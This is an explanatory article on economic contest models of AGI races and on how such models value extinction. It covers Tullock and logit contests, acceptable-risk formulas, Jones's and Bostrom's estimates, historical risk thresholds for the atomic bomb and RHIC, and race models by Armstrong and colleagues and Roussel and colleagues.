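# Extinction-level losses and unbounded disutility in contest models of AGI development

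## What is a contest model of AGI development, and how does it count extinction?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do any intellectual task a person can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and in 2023 the heads of three of them, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a Center for AI Safety statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Economists and philosophers who study this situation often model it as a contest, meaning a game in which rivals spend effort to win a prize that goes wholly or mostly to one of them. In an AGI race, unlike an election or a lawsuit, the effort itself may cause a catastrophe that harms winners and losers alike.

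### The parts of a contest

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, lists five ingredients of a contest: the contenders, the actions open to them, a prize, a cost for each action, and a rule, which economists call the contest success function, that turns everyone's actions into probabilities of winning. A contender's payoff is its probability of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of its effort. Effort is, for example, legal fees in a lawsuit over land or advertising in an election.

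Models of AGI development differ in who competes and for what. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), companies compete for commercial leadership, and each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between racing and pausing, with geopolitical supremacy at stake. Here V stands for the prize in all such models, meaning what a competitor gains by building AGI first and safely, compared with a world in which nobody builds it. The papers mostly use the terms "catastrophe", "disaster" or loss of control, and extinction is the most severe outcome these terms cover.

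The models predict what the contenders will do by solving for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, although either way one friend would have preferred to meet at the other. An equilibrium is stable but need not be good for anyone, and when there are several, the concept alone is not enough to predict which one the players will reach.

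### Three kinds of race

The most common contest success function is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. For two rivals with efforts x₁ and x₂, the first wins with probability

p₁ = x₁^μ / (x₁^μ + x₂^μ)

The number μ sets how strongly a contender's effort affects their chance of winning. When μ = 1, the contest works like a raffle, where a contender who buys two of the three tickets wins two times in three.

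An example with two rivals shows why economists expect contests to be wasteful. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and μ = 1. In equilibrium, each rival spends 25, wins half the time, and nets 25. If both cut back to 10, each would still win half the time but would net 40. However, if one stayed at 10, the other could net about 47 by raising its effort to about 22. The mutual cutback therefore would not hold without an enforceable agreement.

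The logit form replaces powers with exponentials:

p₁ = e^(μx₁) / (e^(μx₁) + e^(μx₂))

In the logit form, a side's chance of success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, whereas in Tullock's form it depends on their ratio. Hirshleifer drew this contrast in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* in 1989. Suppose one side spends 2 and the other 1, with μ = 1. The bigger spender's chance of success is 67 percent in the ratio form and 73 percent in the logit. If both sides spend 100 more, its chance falls to almost exactly 50 percent in the ratio form but stays at 73 percent in the logit.

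Whether the ratio or the logit form fits better depends on what "effort" measures. Corchón points out that the ratio form gives the same odds whether effort is counted in dollars or cents, while the logit form does not, which makes the logit form awkward for spending. It is more natural for time, and Gan uses it with arrival dates in place of efforts, so a lab's odds against a rival depend only on the length of its head start. With Gan's sensitivity of 0.075 per month, a one-year lead multiplies those odds by about 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because Gan chose the sensitivity to make the model reproduce an assumed pace of research.

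In an all-pay auction, the highest effort wins for certain, and every player spends its effort whether or not it wins. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) treats it as the limit of the ratio form when μ grows without bound. As μ shrinks to zero, the contest becomes a lottery that ignores effort. With two equal rivals, the all-pay auction has no equilibrium in fixed efforts, because a rival can slightly outbid any predictable effort. Instead, each player draws its effort at random. For a prize of 100, each is equally likely to choose any amount between 0 and 100. Against such an opponent, an effort of 30 wins 30 percent of the time, so the average winnings are 30, the same as the effort spent. The same holds for every other amount in that range. On average, the two players' combined effort equals the whole prize.

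*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the same rule that the top score wins outright. In its model, a team can raise its score by skimping on safety, but this increases the risk of disaster only if that team wins.

In a preemption game, each player decides when to move and wants to move before the other. Waiting has advantages, since the technology matures and safety research accumulates. But if leading on a given date is worth more than following, each player would like to go slightly earlier than its rival, and this moves the date earlier until leading and following are worth the same. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the deployment of AGI this way. A player in such a game compares launching first with launching second, and the game may not include the option that nobody launches.

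### What a payoff number means

All these models assume that players maximise expected utility. A player assigns a number to each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total. These numbers carry less information than amounts of goodness or badness would, because their zero point and unit are conventions, as with temperature. Doubling every payoff, or adding 50 to each, leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. Contest theorists routinely use this freedom. For instance, the 2024 paper *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* divides each contestant's utility by the value of its prize and notes that the contestant's strategy stays the same.

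Rescaling the payoffs does not change the ratio between two payoff differences. So a payoff of minus 1,000 for extinction is meaningful only relative to the value of the prize and the baseline. If the baseline is 0, a player with this payoff will accept only a very small risk of extinction for a prize worth 1, but almost any risk for a prize worth a million.

From here on, the baseline is the world in which nobody builds AGI. In a competitor's own payoffs, V is how far safe victory lies above that baseline, and D, the extinction loss, is how far extinction lies below it. If a competitor rates safe victory at 100, no AGI at 0, and extinction at −900, its D is nine times its V. The same preferences can be written on a shifted and smaller scale, with victory at 1, no AGI at 0.9, and extinction at 0. These numbers describe the same competitor, although they look much milder, because extinction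 is still nine times as far below the baseline as victory is above it.

### Three ways to enter extinction

The simplest treatment gives extinction a payoff of zero, the same as gaining nothing, which means setting D to zero. A developer might, for example, choose between two projects that each have a 50 percent chance of producing a safe AGI worth 100 to the developer. If the first project fails, the developer gains nothing and humanity survives, whereas everyone dies if the second fails. With extinction at zero, both projects have an expected payoff of 50, so the developer has no reason to prefer the one whose failure would leave humanity alive.

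| Payoff for extinction | Project that may fizzle | Project that may kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| −1,000 (D is ten times V) | 50 | −450 |
| Minus infinity | 50 | Minus infinity |

Giving disaster a payoff of 0 does not always imply this assumption. Whether it does depends on the payoffs of the other outcomes. Armstrong and colleagues give success 1, disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), losing the race is as bad as the disaster, but at e = 0.1 a rival's success is worth 0.9, and the disaster is far worse than losing. Their model has no outcome in which nobody builds AI, so it does not determine D, as defined above. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every firm receives the zero for disaster, so the disaster hits all of them equally.

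In more recent models, firms have something to lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's contest, a lab that survives but doesn't win the prize keeps the value of its business, which a catastrophe would wipe out. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms keep earning from technology they have already built unless a disaster ends all payoffs. They link this to economic research on the value of life, where the gap between being alive and being dead determines how much risk of death a person will accept for more consumption. A zero payoff in these two papers therefore represents a loss, and its size depends on what the firm had before the catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth three times as much as a surviving lab's business, so for a lab that misses the prize, the loss from extinction equals a third of the prize. That may be a fair measure of a company's financial loss, but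 it looks very low as a measure of the loss of humanity.

A modeller can instead state the loss explicitly as a finite number of any size. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the loss from uncontrolled AI against it. They explicitly allow the loss to exceed 1 because extinction may outweigh any strategic gain. If the zero of their scale marks a world without AGI, their loss equals D divided by V. Tan also subtracts a loss D for both players when AGI goes wrong. He describes the ruin as "unbounded", but the D in his equations is finite, and his algebra relies on that. This treatment is the most flexible of those available, but the modeller has to decide how bad extinction is because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

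The remaining option is to give extinction no finite payoff. Infinite disutility sets the payoff at minus infinity. Lexical priority expresses a similar idea without infinite numbers. The decision-maker ranks options first by their probability of extinction, and considers the prize only to break exact ties.

### When racing pays

With V and D on one scale, a single comparison describes each competitor's decision. It is a rearrangement of expected utility that makes it easier to set different models side by side, though none of the papers above uses quite this form.

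Take the rivals' conduct as given, and let a competitor compare racing with holding back. Call G the expected gain in prize from racing. It includes better odds of a safe victory and any reduced chance of ending up under a rival's control, less the cost of the extra effort. Call Δp the marginal extinction risk, the change in the total probability of extinction that comes from this one competitor's decision to race. For a finite D, the competitor gains from racing when

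G − Δp·D > 0

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and racing raises a lab's chance of a safe win from 20 to 45 percent. Ignoring other costs, G is 25. If racing also raises the total probability of extinction from 10 to 12 percent, Δp is 0.02. The lab then races only if D is below 1,250, or 12.5 times the prize.

Δp is the amount that a lab's decision to race adds to the total probability of extinction. D multiplies only this added risk, not the full risk from the lab's own AGI. Suppose that AGI would carry a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If the lab stands aside and a rival builds an equally dangerous system in its place, the world still faces a 10 percent chance of extinction, so the lab's Δp is zero.

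As D grows, G matters less and less, and the sign of Δp settles the matter:

- Where Δp is positive, a large enough D makes the competitor hold back. Gan's labs face this kind of trade-off, since each lab's research adds hazard of its own to that of the others.
- Where Δp is zero, D drops out of the comparison and the prize alone decides, however terrible extinction is. Tan's basic model has this structure.
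- Where Δp is negative, because the competitor believes that its own AGI would be safer than the one its rival would otherwise build, a larger D is a further reason to race.

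## Does any positive risk of extinction become unacceptable?

Suppose a decision-maker has no rivals. If it holds back, nobody builds AGI, so its marginal extinction risk Δp is the probability p that its own AGI would kill everyone. A large extinction loss affects the decision most in this case, because nobody else can cause the catastrophe if the decision-maker holds back.

### The highest acceptable risk

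Building AGI brings V with probability 1 − p and costs D with probability p. Not building brings zero, because V and D both start from the world without AGI. Building is at least as good as not building when

(1 − p)V − pD ≥ 0

Solving for p gives the acceptable risk, p*, which is the highest probability of extinction at which building still breaks even:

p* = V / (V + D)

| Extinction loss D | Acceptable risk p* |
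|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| Equal to V | 50% |
| 9 times V | 10% |
| 99 times V | 1% |
| A million times V | About one in a million |

When D is much larger than V, the highest acceptable risk, p*, is close to V/D, so making extinction ten times as bad cuts it to about a tenth. Any given positive risk becomes unacceptable if D is large enough. A risk of one in a thousand, for example, becomes unacceptable when D exceeds 999 times V. But p* stays above zero while D is finite, so some smaller positive risk is always acceptable. An expected-utility maximiser who refuses every positive risk must therefore treat extinction as infinitely bad.

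### Whose lives count

The size of D depends first on whose lives the decision-maker counts. Economists value a single life by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses this figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live. That comes to $250,000 per year of life, which he notes is about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

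Such figures hold only for small risks. If V and D were both $10 million, p* would be 50 percent, but few people would accept a coin flip between death and $10 million. The first million improves a person's life far more than the tenth, so the prize is worth less than its dollar value suggests.

Applying the same $10 million price to all 8 billion people alive gives $80 quadrillion. This is high for the world as a whole because the price reflects American incomes, but it shows the scale. If safe AGI were worth $1 trillion to humanity, or $125 per person, p* would be about one in 80,000.

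Counting future generations can make the loss even larger. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that at least 10⁵⁸ human lives could be lived in the reachable universe, counting minds that run on computers. If humanity could reach that future without AGI, extinction would forfeit those lives, and D would be more than 10⁴⁸ times the loss of the people now alive. If humanity needs AGI to get there, those lives belong in V instead, and the same estimate pushes p* towards 100 percent. The effect of future people on the acceptable risk therefore depends on what the decision-maker assumes would happen to them without AGI.

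### How far the valuation moves the answer

Jones (2024, *American Economic Review: Insights*) shows how sensitive p* is to the value of extra wealth. In his models, γ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare has no upper limit. At γ = 2 or 3, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

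In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. With log utility, society runs it for 40 years, after which consumption is up 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent total chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society never turns the AI on, even with log utility. Jones made up both annual risks to illustrate the trade-off.

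Jones's second model has a single extinction risk at the moment of adoption, and society adopts the AI if this risk is below a cutoff, which is the same as p*. He sets the payoff of extinction at zero, so D is the welfare humanity would have had without the AI, and V is the welfare the AI adds.

The largest possible prize is infinite consumption starting at once. With γ = 2, a year at today's American consumption is worth 6 in Jones's units, and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would already raise the time-discounted average to 6.5. Infinite consumption therefore adds only 0.5, while extinction takes away 6.5, so p* is 0.5/7, or about 7 percent.

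| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or 3, halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, matters more than infinite wealth. Extra years of life are not subject to the ceiling on utility from consumption, and Jones describes them as being in the same units as extinction risk.

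A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Jones omits the true arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues the risky options. The objection has some force against the figures above, which discount the future. But Jones also tries a much lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, this lowers the cutoff from 7 to 3 percent, and the cutoff approaches zero as the discounting disappears. If the AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate instead raises the cutoff, from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time, in every future generation. In a simpler example from Jones, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Without discounting, V equals D, and a utilitarian would accept a 50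 percent chance of extinction.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches even higher figures by counting only the people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. At the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would live about another 1,400 years. V is then 1,360 years and D is 40 years, so launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97 percent.

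The limit falls quickly as the prize shrinks. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a limit of 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, and 67 percent if it also makes life twice as good. Discounting matters just as much. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, the limit drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future.

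Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does not present the 97 percent figure as a policy recommendation. He leaves the question of future generations to later work and warns that the best timing, all things considered, depends on factors outside his models. In his later models, an initial risk of 50 percent justifies waiting about nine years, even without discounting, if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year.

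Both papers treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths, at least in their main calculations. Jones notes that his planner is indifferent between 10 percent of the population dying and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. He adds that many people think the second is worse, and that this could justify a lower limit on acceptable risk. Bostrom similarly lets his probability of doom stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. These calculations understate D for anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the deaths it involves.

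### An infinite loss by accident

A modeller can also make extinction infinitely bad without meaning to. With log utility, or any γ above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the modeller represents extinction as zero consumption, because dead people consume nothing, D becomes infinite and p* becomes zero. This result follows from a formula that economists chose to describe how living people value money, so it isn't a finding about extinction.

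Suppose γ = 2 and welfare is −1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Today's welfare is then −1, and infinite consumption would bring it to 0, so V is 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the modeller might assign extinction a tiny positive consumption. If that consumption is 0.01, welfare is −100, D is 99, and p* is 1 percent. If it is 0.000001, p* is one in a million. In this example, the acceptable risk always equals the arbitrary consumption level assigned to extinction.

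Jones avoids the problem by giving death its own payoff of zero and adding a constant to the welfare of the living. For γ = 2, a year of life at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c, with today's consumption set to 1. A year is worth 6 at today's consumption and zero, the same as death, at one-seventh of that level. Below this, life is worth less than death, and its value falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. This describes extreme poverty poorly, but it shows that having almost nothing and being dead are separate outcomes that need separate payoffs.

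### The case for accepting no risk

Some people deliberately treat the loss as infinite. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell (1982) argued that although nuclear war might well not cause extinction, the stake was infinite, and even a small chance of an infinite loss counts as infinite. He concluded that humanity should treat the possibility of extinction as seriously as it would treat the certainty. His reason was that someone remains to recover from every other loss, whereas extinction would end all human purposes at once.

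When D is finite but much larger than V, doubling the prize nearly doubles p*, the highest chance of extinction that the decision-maker may accept. If D is 99 times V, for instance, doubling V raises p* from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Someone who shares Schell's view would say that humanity's survival can't be traded against wealth or power in this way. One can hold this moral position without assigning extinction a utility of minus infinity, which creates problems of its own.

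People who have faced such a decision seem to have set the acceptable risk above zero. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the air. In a 1991 interview published in John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, recalled checking the idea and finding it incredibly unlikely. The physicist Emil Konopinski and colleagues later confirmed this in more detail, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

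The number comes from Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for *American Weekly* in 1959. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent (2003) reports that Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

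It is also unclear where the number came from. Konopinski and colleagues gave no probability, and Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced one. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent contacted Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did state the figure, since Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account.

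The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate of the danger, but it may still show how much risk Compton thought acceptable. A limit of three in a million implies that he considered extinction about 333,000 times as bad as going ahead safely was good. According to Buck, Compton also said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that statement rules out any risk, whereas the numerical limit allows a small one.

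Kent was writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the Earth's matter into more of themselves. Dar and colleagues used astronomical observations to argue that the chance of a quick catastrophe over the machine's ten-year life was below one in 50 million. Kent multiplied this by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. Busza and colleagues' most cautious limit was one in 100,000, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

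Kent found errors in how the physicists interpreted their own limits on the risk. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a risk of one in 50 million, the Earth's chance of destruction would be about 63 percent. Busza and colleagues described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew such claims after Kent criticised them.

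These figures are upper limits, and the real danger may have been zero. Busza and colleagues thought theoretical arguments alone ruled out a catastrophe, and Kent did not try to assess those arguments. He objected to the standard of safety, arguing that the risk of catastrophe would have to be below about one in 10¹⁵ per year to be consistent with how governments limit radiation hazards, even with no value placed on future generations. Counting them could justify a limit many orders of magnitude lower. He also wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it.

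Even Kent's standard allows some risk, although it is hard to see how anyone could show that a project meets it. A companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, points out that even a one-in-a-million probability of error is alarmingly high when scientists are trying to rule out a global catastrophe. A safety argument with that chance of being wrong cannot by itself establish a risk as low as one in 10¹⁵. The physicists could at least cite the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray collisions, but AGI has no comparable record.

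### Abstaining also carries a risk

A rule against any positive risk of extinction is impractical because no available option meets it. Even without AGI, humanity could die out, for example in an engineered pandemic. Bostrom makes this point when he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He cites both the 170,000 people who die each day and a continuing risk to humanity's survival, which he expects new technologies to increase. Only the risk to humanity's survival bears on a rule about extinction, while the daily deaths are a reason to value the prize more highly.

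The formula for p* can include this background risk. Let b be the probability of extinction if nobody builds AGI, and let p be the total probability if somebody does. V and D now start from a world without AGI that survives. Abstaining has an expected payoff of −bD, and the break-even point becomes

p* = (V + bD) / (V + D)

If b is 2 percent and D is 99 times V, the acceptable risk is about 3 percent rather than 1 percent. As D grows without limit, p* falls towards b rather than zero. A decision-maker who cares only about survival should therefore choose the option with the lower total risk, which may or may not be abstaining.

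Whether building AGI is safer than abstaining can depend on the time horizon. Suppose humanity faces a 2 percent risk of extinction in each century without AGI, while building AGI would bring a one-time 5 percent risk and then remove all others. Over two centuries, abstaining is slightly safer, with a total risk of about 4 percent. Over five centuries, its total risk is nearly 10 percent, so building is safer. If AGI didn't reduce the other risks, abstaining would be safer over any period.

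Schell's argument survives this objection if we restate it as a demand to minimise the chance of extinction. Giving up nuclear weapons could satisfy that demand without making the world perfectly safe. For AGI, the demand may favour delay over building now or abstaining forever. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of deployment against the background risk, which is the risk of extinction from other causes while we wait. If only survival matters, waiting another year helps if it lowers the risk from AGI by more than that year's background risk. Cutting the AGI risk from 10 to 9.5 percent would justify a year with a background risk of 0.1 percent.

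Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He argues that selfish actors should accept even higher risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, someone who would launch at a 20 percent risk but not at 30 percent might stop waiting and launch if a technique lowered the risk from 30 to 15 percent.

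## How does the race change as the loss from extinction grows?

Unlike a lone decision-maker, a competitor that drops out removes only its own contribution to the danger. The effect of a larger extinction loss D therefore depends on how each competitor's effort affects the total risk. In the simplest case, every unit of effort by any competitor makes extinction slightly more likely, so a larger D should slow the race.

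### When all effort adds to the risk

The following example is an illustration and does not come from any of the published models. Several rivals, n in number, compete under Tullock's ratio rule with μ = 1, so a rival that spends xᵢ out of a total effort X wins with probability xᵢ/X. Humanity survives with probability e^(−kX), where k measures how dangerous a unit of effort is. Effort has no other cost. A rival's expected payoff is

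e^(−kX) · (V·xᵢ/X + D) − D

If humanity survives, the rival gets its expected share of the prize and keeps everything it already had, which is worth D. A little more effort raises its chance of winning but puts both of these at greater risk. In equilibrium, with all rivals spending the same amount, the gain and the loss from a little more effort are equal:

V(n − 1)/(nX) = k(V/n + D)

The left side is the extra expected prize, and the right side is the extra expected loss. Solving for total effort gives

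X = (n − 1)V / (k(V + nD))

The danger k cancels out of kX, so the equilibrium probability of extinction depends only on the number of rivals and the ratio of D to V. If AGI work becomes twice as dangerous, the rivals do half as much of it. For two rivals, the results are:

| Extinction loss D | Probability of extinction | Expected loss from extinction, each | Expected payoff, each |
|---|---|---|---|
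| 0 | 63% | 0 | 0.18V |
| V | 28% | 0.28V | 0.07V |
| 10V | 4.7% | 0.47V | 0.01V |
| 100V | 0.5% | 0.50V | 0.001V |

A larger loss deters these rivals. At D = 0, which describes a competitor with nothing to lose except the prize, the race is more likely than not to kill everyone. At D = 100V, the chance is one in 200. But the rivals are no better off, because the probability of extinction falls only about as fast as the loss grows. Each rival's expected loss approaches V/2, which is what it expects to win. Their combined expected loss therefore approaches the full value of the prize, as in an all-pay auction, but it comes from the risk of extinction instead of from bids. If both cut their effort by 99 percent, each would net almost V/2, but as in an ordinary contest, the cut would not hold without an enforceable agreement.

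With three rivals, the outcome is worse than if nobody had built AGI. For a large D, each expects to win V/3 and lose 2V/3 through extinction, for a net loss of V/3. Each suffers the risk from everyone's effort, whereas a contender in an ordinary contest bears only the burden of its own. A rival still has no reason to quit, because it would give up its chance of winning and still face the risk from the other two. If they kept up their effort, it would expect to lose about 0.44V.

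Adding rivals raises the risk in this example. At D = 10V, the probability of extinction is 4.7 percent with two rivals and 6.2 percent with three, and it never exceeds 9.5 percent however many rivals there are. The number of rivals has a much larger effect in other contests. In Gan's baseline, two labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to making AI more capable, three labs devote 50 percent, and four or five devote 95 percent, which is the model's maximum.

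Rivals may also disagree about how bad extinction would be. If their losses are D₁ and D₂, total effort becomes V/(k(V + D₁ + D₂)), and the first rival wins with probability (V + D₂)/(2V + D₁ + D₂). Suppose the first rival considers extinction 100 times as bad as winning is good, and the second considers it 10 times as bad. The probability of extinction is then 0.9 percent, much lower than if both had a loss of 10V. The first rival's restraint lets the second reduce its effort too, because a cautious opponent takes less effort to beat. But the more worried rival wins only about 10 percent of the time, so the rival that fears extinction less will usually build AGI.

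### When effort stops altogether

In the example above, effort shrinks as D grows but never reaches zero, even if extinction is a billion times as bad as winning is good. Under the ratio rule, if both rivals spent nothing, either could secure the whole prize with a tiny effort, and for any finite D, some effort is small enough to make this worthwhile.

In a logit contest, by contrast, a tiny effort improves the odds only slightly. Let a be the sensitivity of the odds to a difference in effort. When two rivals spend the same amount, a little more effort raises a rival's chance of winning at a rate of a/4, which is worth aV/4. It also costs k(V/2 + D) in added risk, so both rivals spend nothing once

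D ≥ V(a/(4k) − 1/2)

Suppose a rival's first unit of effort adds about 10 percentage points to its chance of winning and 1 point to the risk of extinction. The race then stops when D reaches 9.5V. Below that level, the rivals cannot settle on any equal effort short of the maximum, because each would gain by doing slightly more than the other. A small change in D near the threshold can therefore change the race a lot, whereas it would barely matter in the ratio contest.

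Neither rule describes a moratorium well. Under the ratio rule, even a trivial effort is certain to produce AGI if humanity survives. Under the logit rule, someone wins the prize even if nobody makes any effort. A more realistic rule would allow for the possibility that nobody succeeds. For instance, a rival's chance of winning could be xᵢ/(X + r), where r is the effort that gives a lone developer an even chance of building AGI. The first unit of effort then raises the expected prize by V/r and the expected loss from extinction by kD, so all effort stops once D reaches V/(kr). If the effort needed for an even chance of success carries an extinction risk of about 10 percent, the threshold is 10V. A finite loss can therefore end a race completely if a token effort has little chance of producing AGI.

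### When teams trade safety for speed

In the examples so far, teams can reduce the risk only by doing less. Armstrong and colleagues instead let each team choose a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will work safely if the team wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to c equally likely. When c is low, cutting corners on safety matters more than skill.

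A larger D lowers the enmity e between the teams. On any scale of payoffs,

e = (win − lose) / (win − doom)

If losing to a safe rival is as good as a world without AGI, then e = V/(V + D), which is also the acceptable risk p*. If losing is worse than that, e is larger, but it still approaches zero as D grows. A team with a very large D therefore behaves like one that hardly minds its rival winning. It may dislike its rival as much as before, but what it loses if the rival wins safely is small compared with what it loses from extinction.

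Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table rewrites their formulas in terms of V and D for two teams, assuming that c = 1 and that a team values losing the race the same as no AGI being built.

| Extinction loss D | Enmity e | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
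| V | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 9V | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 9.7% |
| 99V | 0.01 | 0% | 34% | 1.0% |

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a sufficiently large loss makes the race completely safe. Every team picks the same safety level and wins with probability 1/n. Lowering safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by c, and a win is worth e·s more than a rival's win. The added risk reduces the team's expected payoff by the same small amount times 1/n, because its safety level matters only if it wins. These effects balance at s = c/(en), and the teams take full precautions once the loss from extinction, D, is at least V(n/c − 1). With c = 1, this threshold is V for two teams and 4V for five.

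When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety level below the leader's by the gap in their capabilities. This is worthwhile only if the gap is less than e times the leader's safety level, so the leader sets its safety level at the gap divided by e, which is just low enough to discourage the second team. At D = 99V, a capability lead of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough for the leader to take full precautions. The remaining 1 percent risk comes from the rare cases in which the two teams are almost tied.

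With private information, by contrast, the risk falls only from 67 percent to 33 percent as D grows without limit. Each team knows how capable it is but not how capable its competition is, and weaker teams are less careful. A team that takes more care makes its own AI less dangerous, but it also becomes more likely to lose to a weaker team whose AI would be more dangerous. When D is very large, the teams' scores are almost equal, so a little extra caution can turn a likely winner into a likely loser. Each team is then already doing nearly all it can on its own to reduce the total risk, so a still larger D gives it little reason to change.

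If both teams took full precautions, the risk would be zero. But the weakest possible teams would have almost no chance of winning, so they would gain by being slightly less careful. Somewhat stronger teams would respond by being less careful too, and so on up the range of capability. Adding competitors lowers the risk in this extreme case. With five teams, it approaches 17 percent, compared with 33 percent for two, because the best of five teams is likely to be more capable and can therefore be more cautious.

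Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that information makes a race more dangerous. In the table, the least-informed teams are indeed the safest. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on enmity, as they also point out, and when D is large, public capabilities are far safer. The gap partly reflects their assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, so a little more caution can lose the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study the same information conditions but allow the better performer to lose. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

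### Racing or pausing

Governments may be able to choose only whether to race or pause, not how much effort to spend or how many precautions to take. Roussel and colleagues model two states facing this choice in a preprint from May 2026. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. An AI built by a racing state has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one built by a pausing state is always safe.

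Pausing in this model means developing superintelligence slowly and carefully, so a state that pauses can still win. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one pauses, its chance falls to 18 percent and the racing state's rises to 82 percent. These last two figures assume the baseline value of 0.1 for σ, which measures how much luck affects the outcome.

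Roussel and colleagues identify four kinds of strategic situation, depending on which outcomes are stable:

- In **Preemption**, both states race.
- In **Trust**, both may pause or both may race, and each prefers to do what the other does.
- In **Safe Harmony**, both pause, and neither would race even if the other did.
- In **Subversion**, the leading state pauses while the weaker one races.

With equal states and W = 1, the situation is Preemption if the loss from extinction, C, is below 1.6, Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9. Each threshold is the gain in prize from racing, G, divided by the extinction risk that racing adds, Δp. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50 to 69.5 percent and the total extinction risk from zero to 12.3 percent. Racing is therefore worse than pausing when C exceeds 0.195/0.123, or about 1.6.

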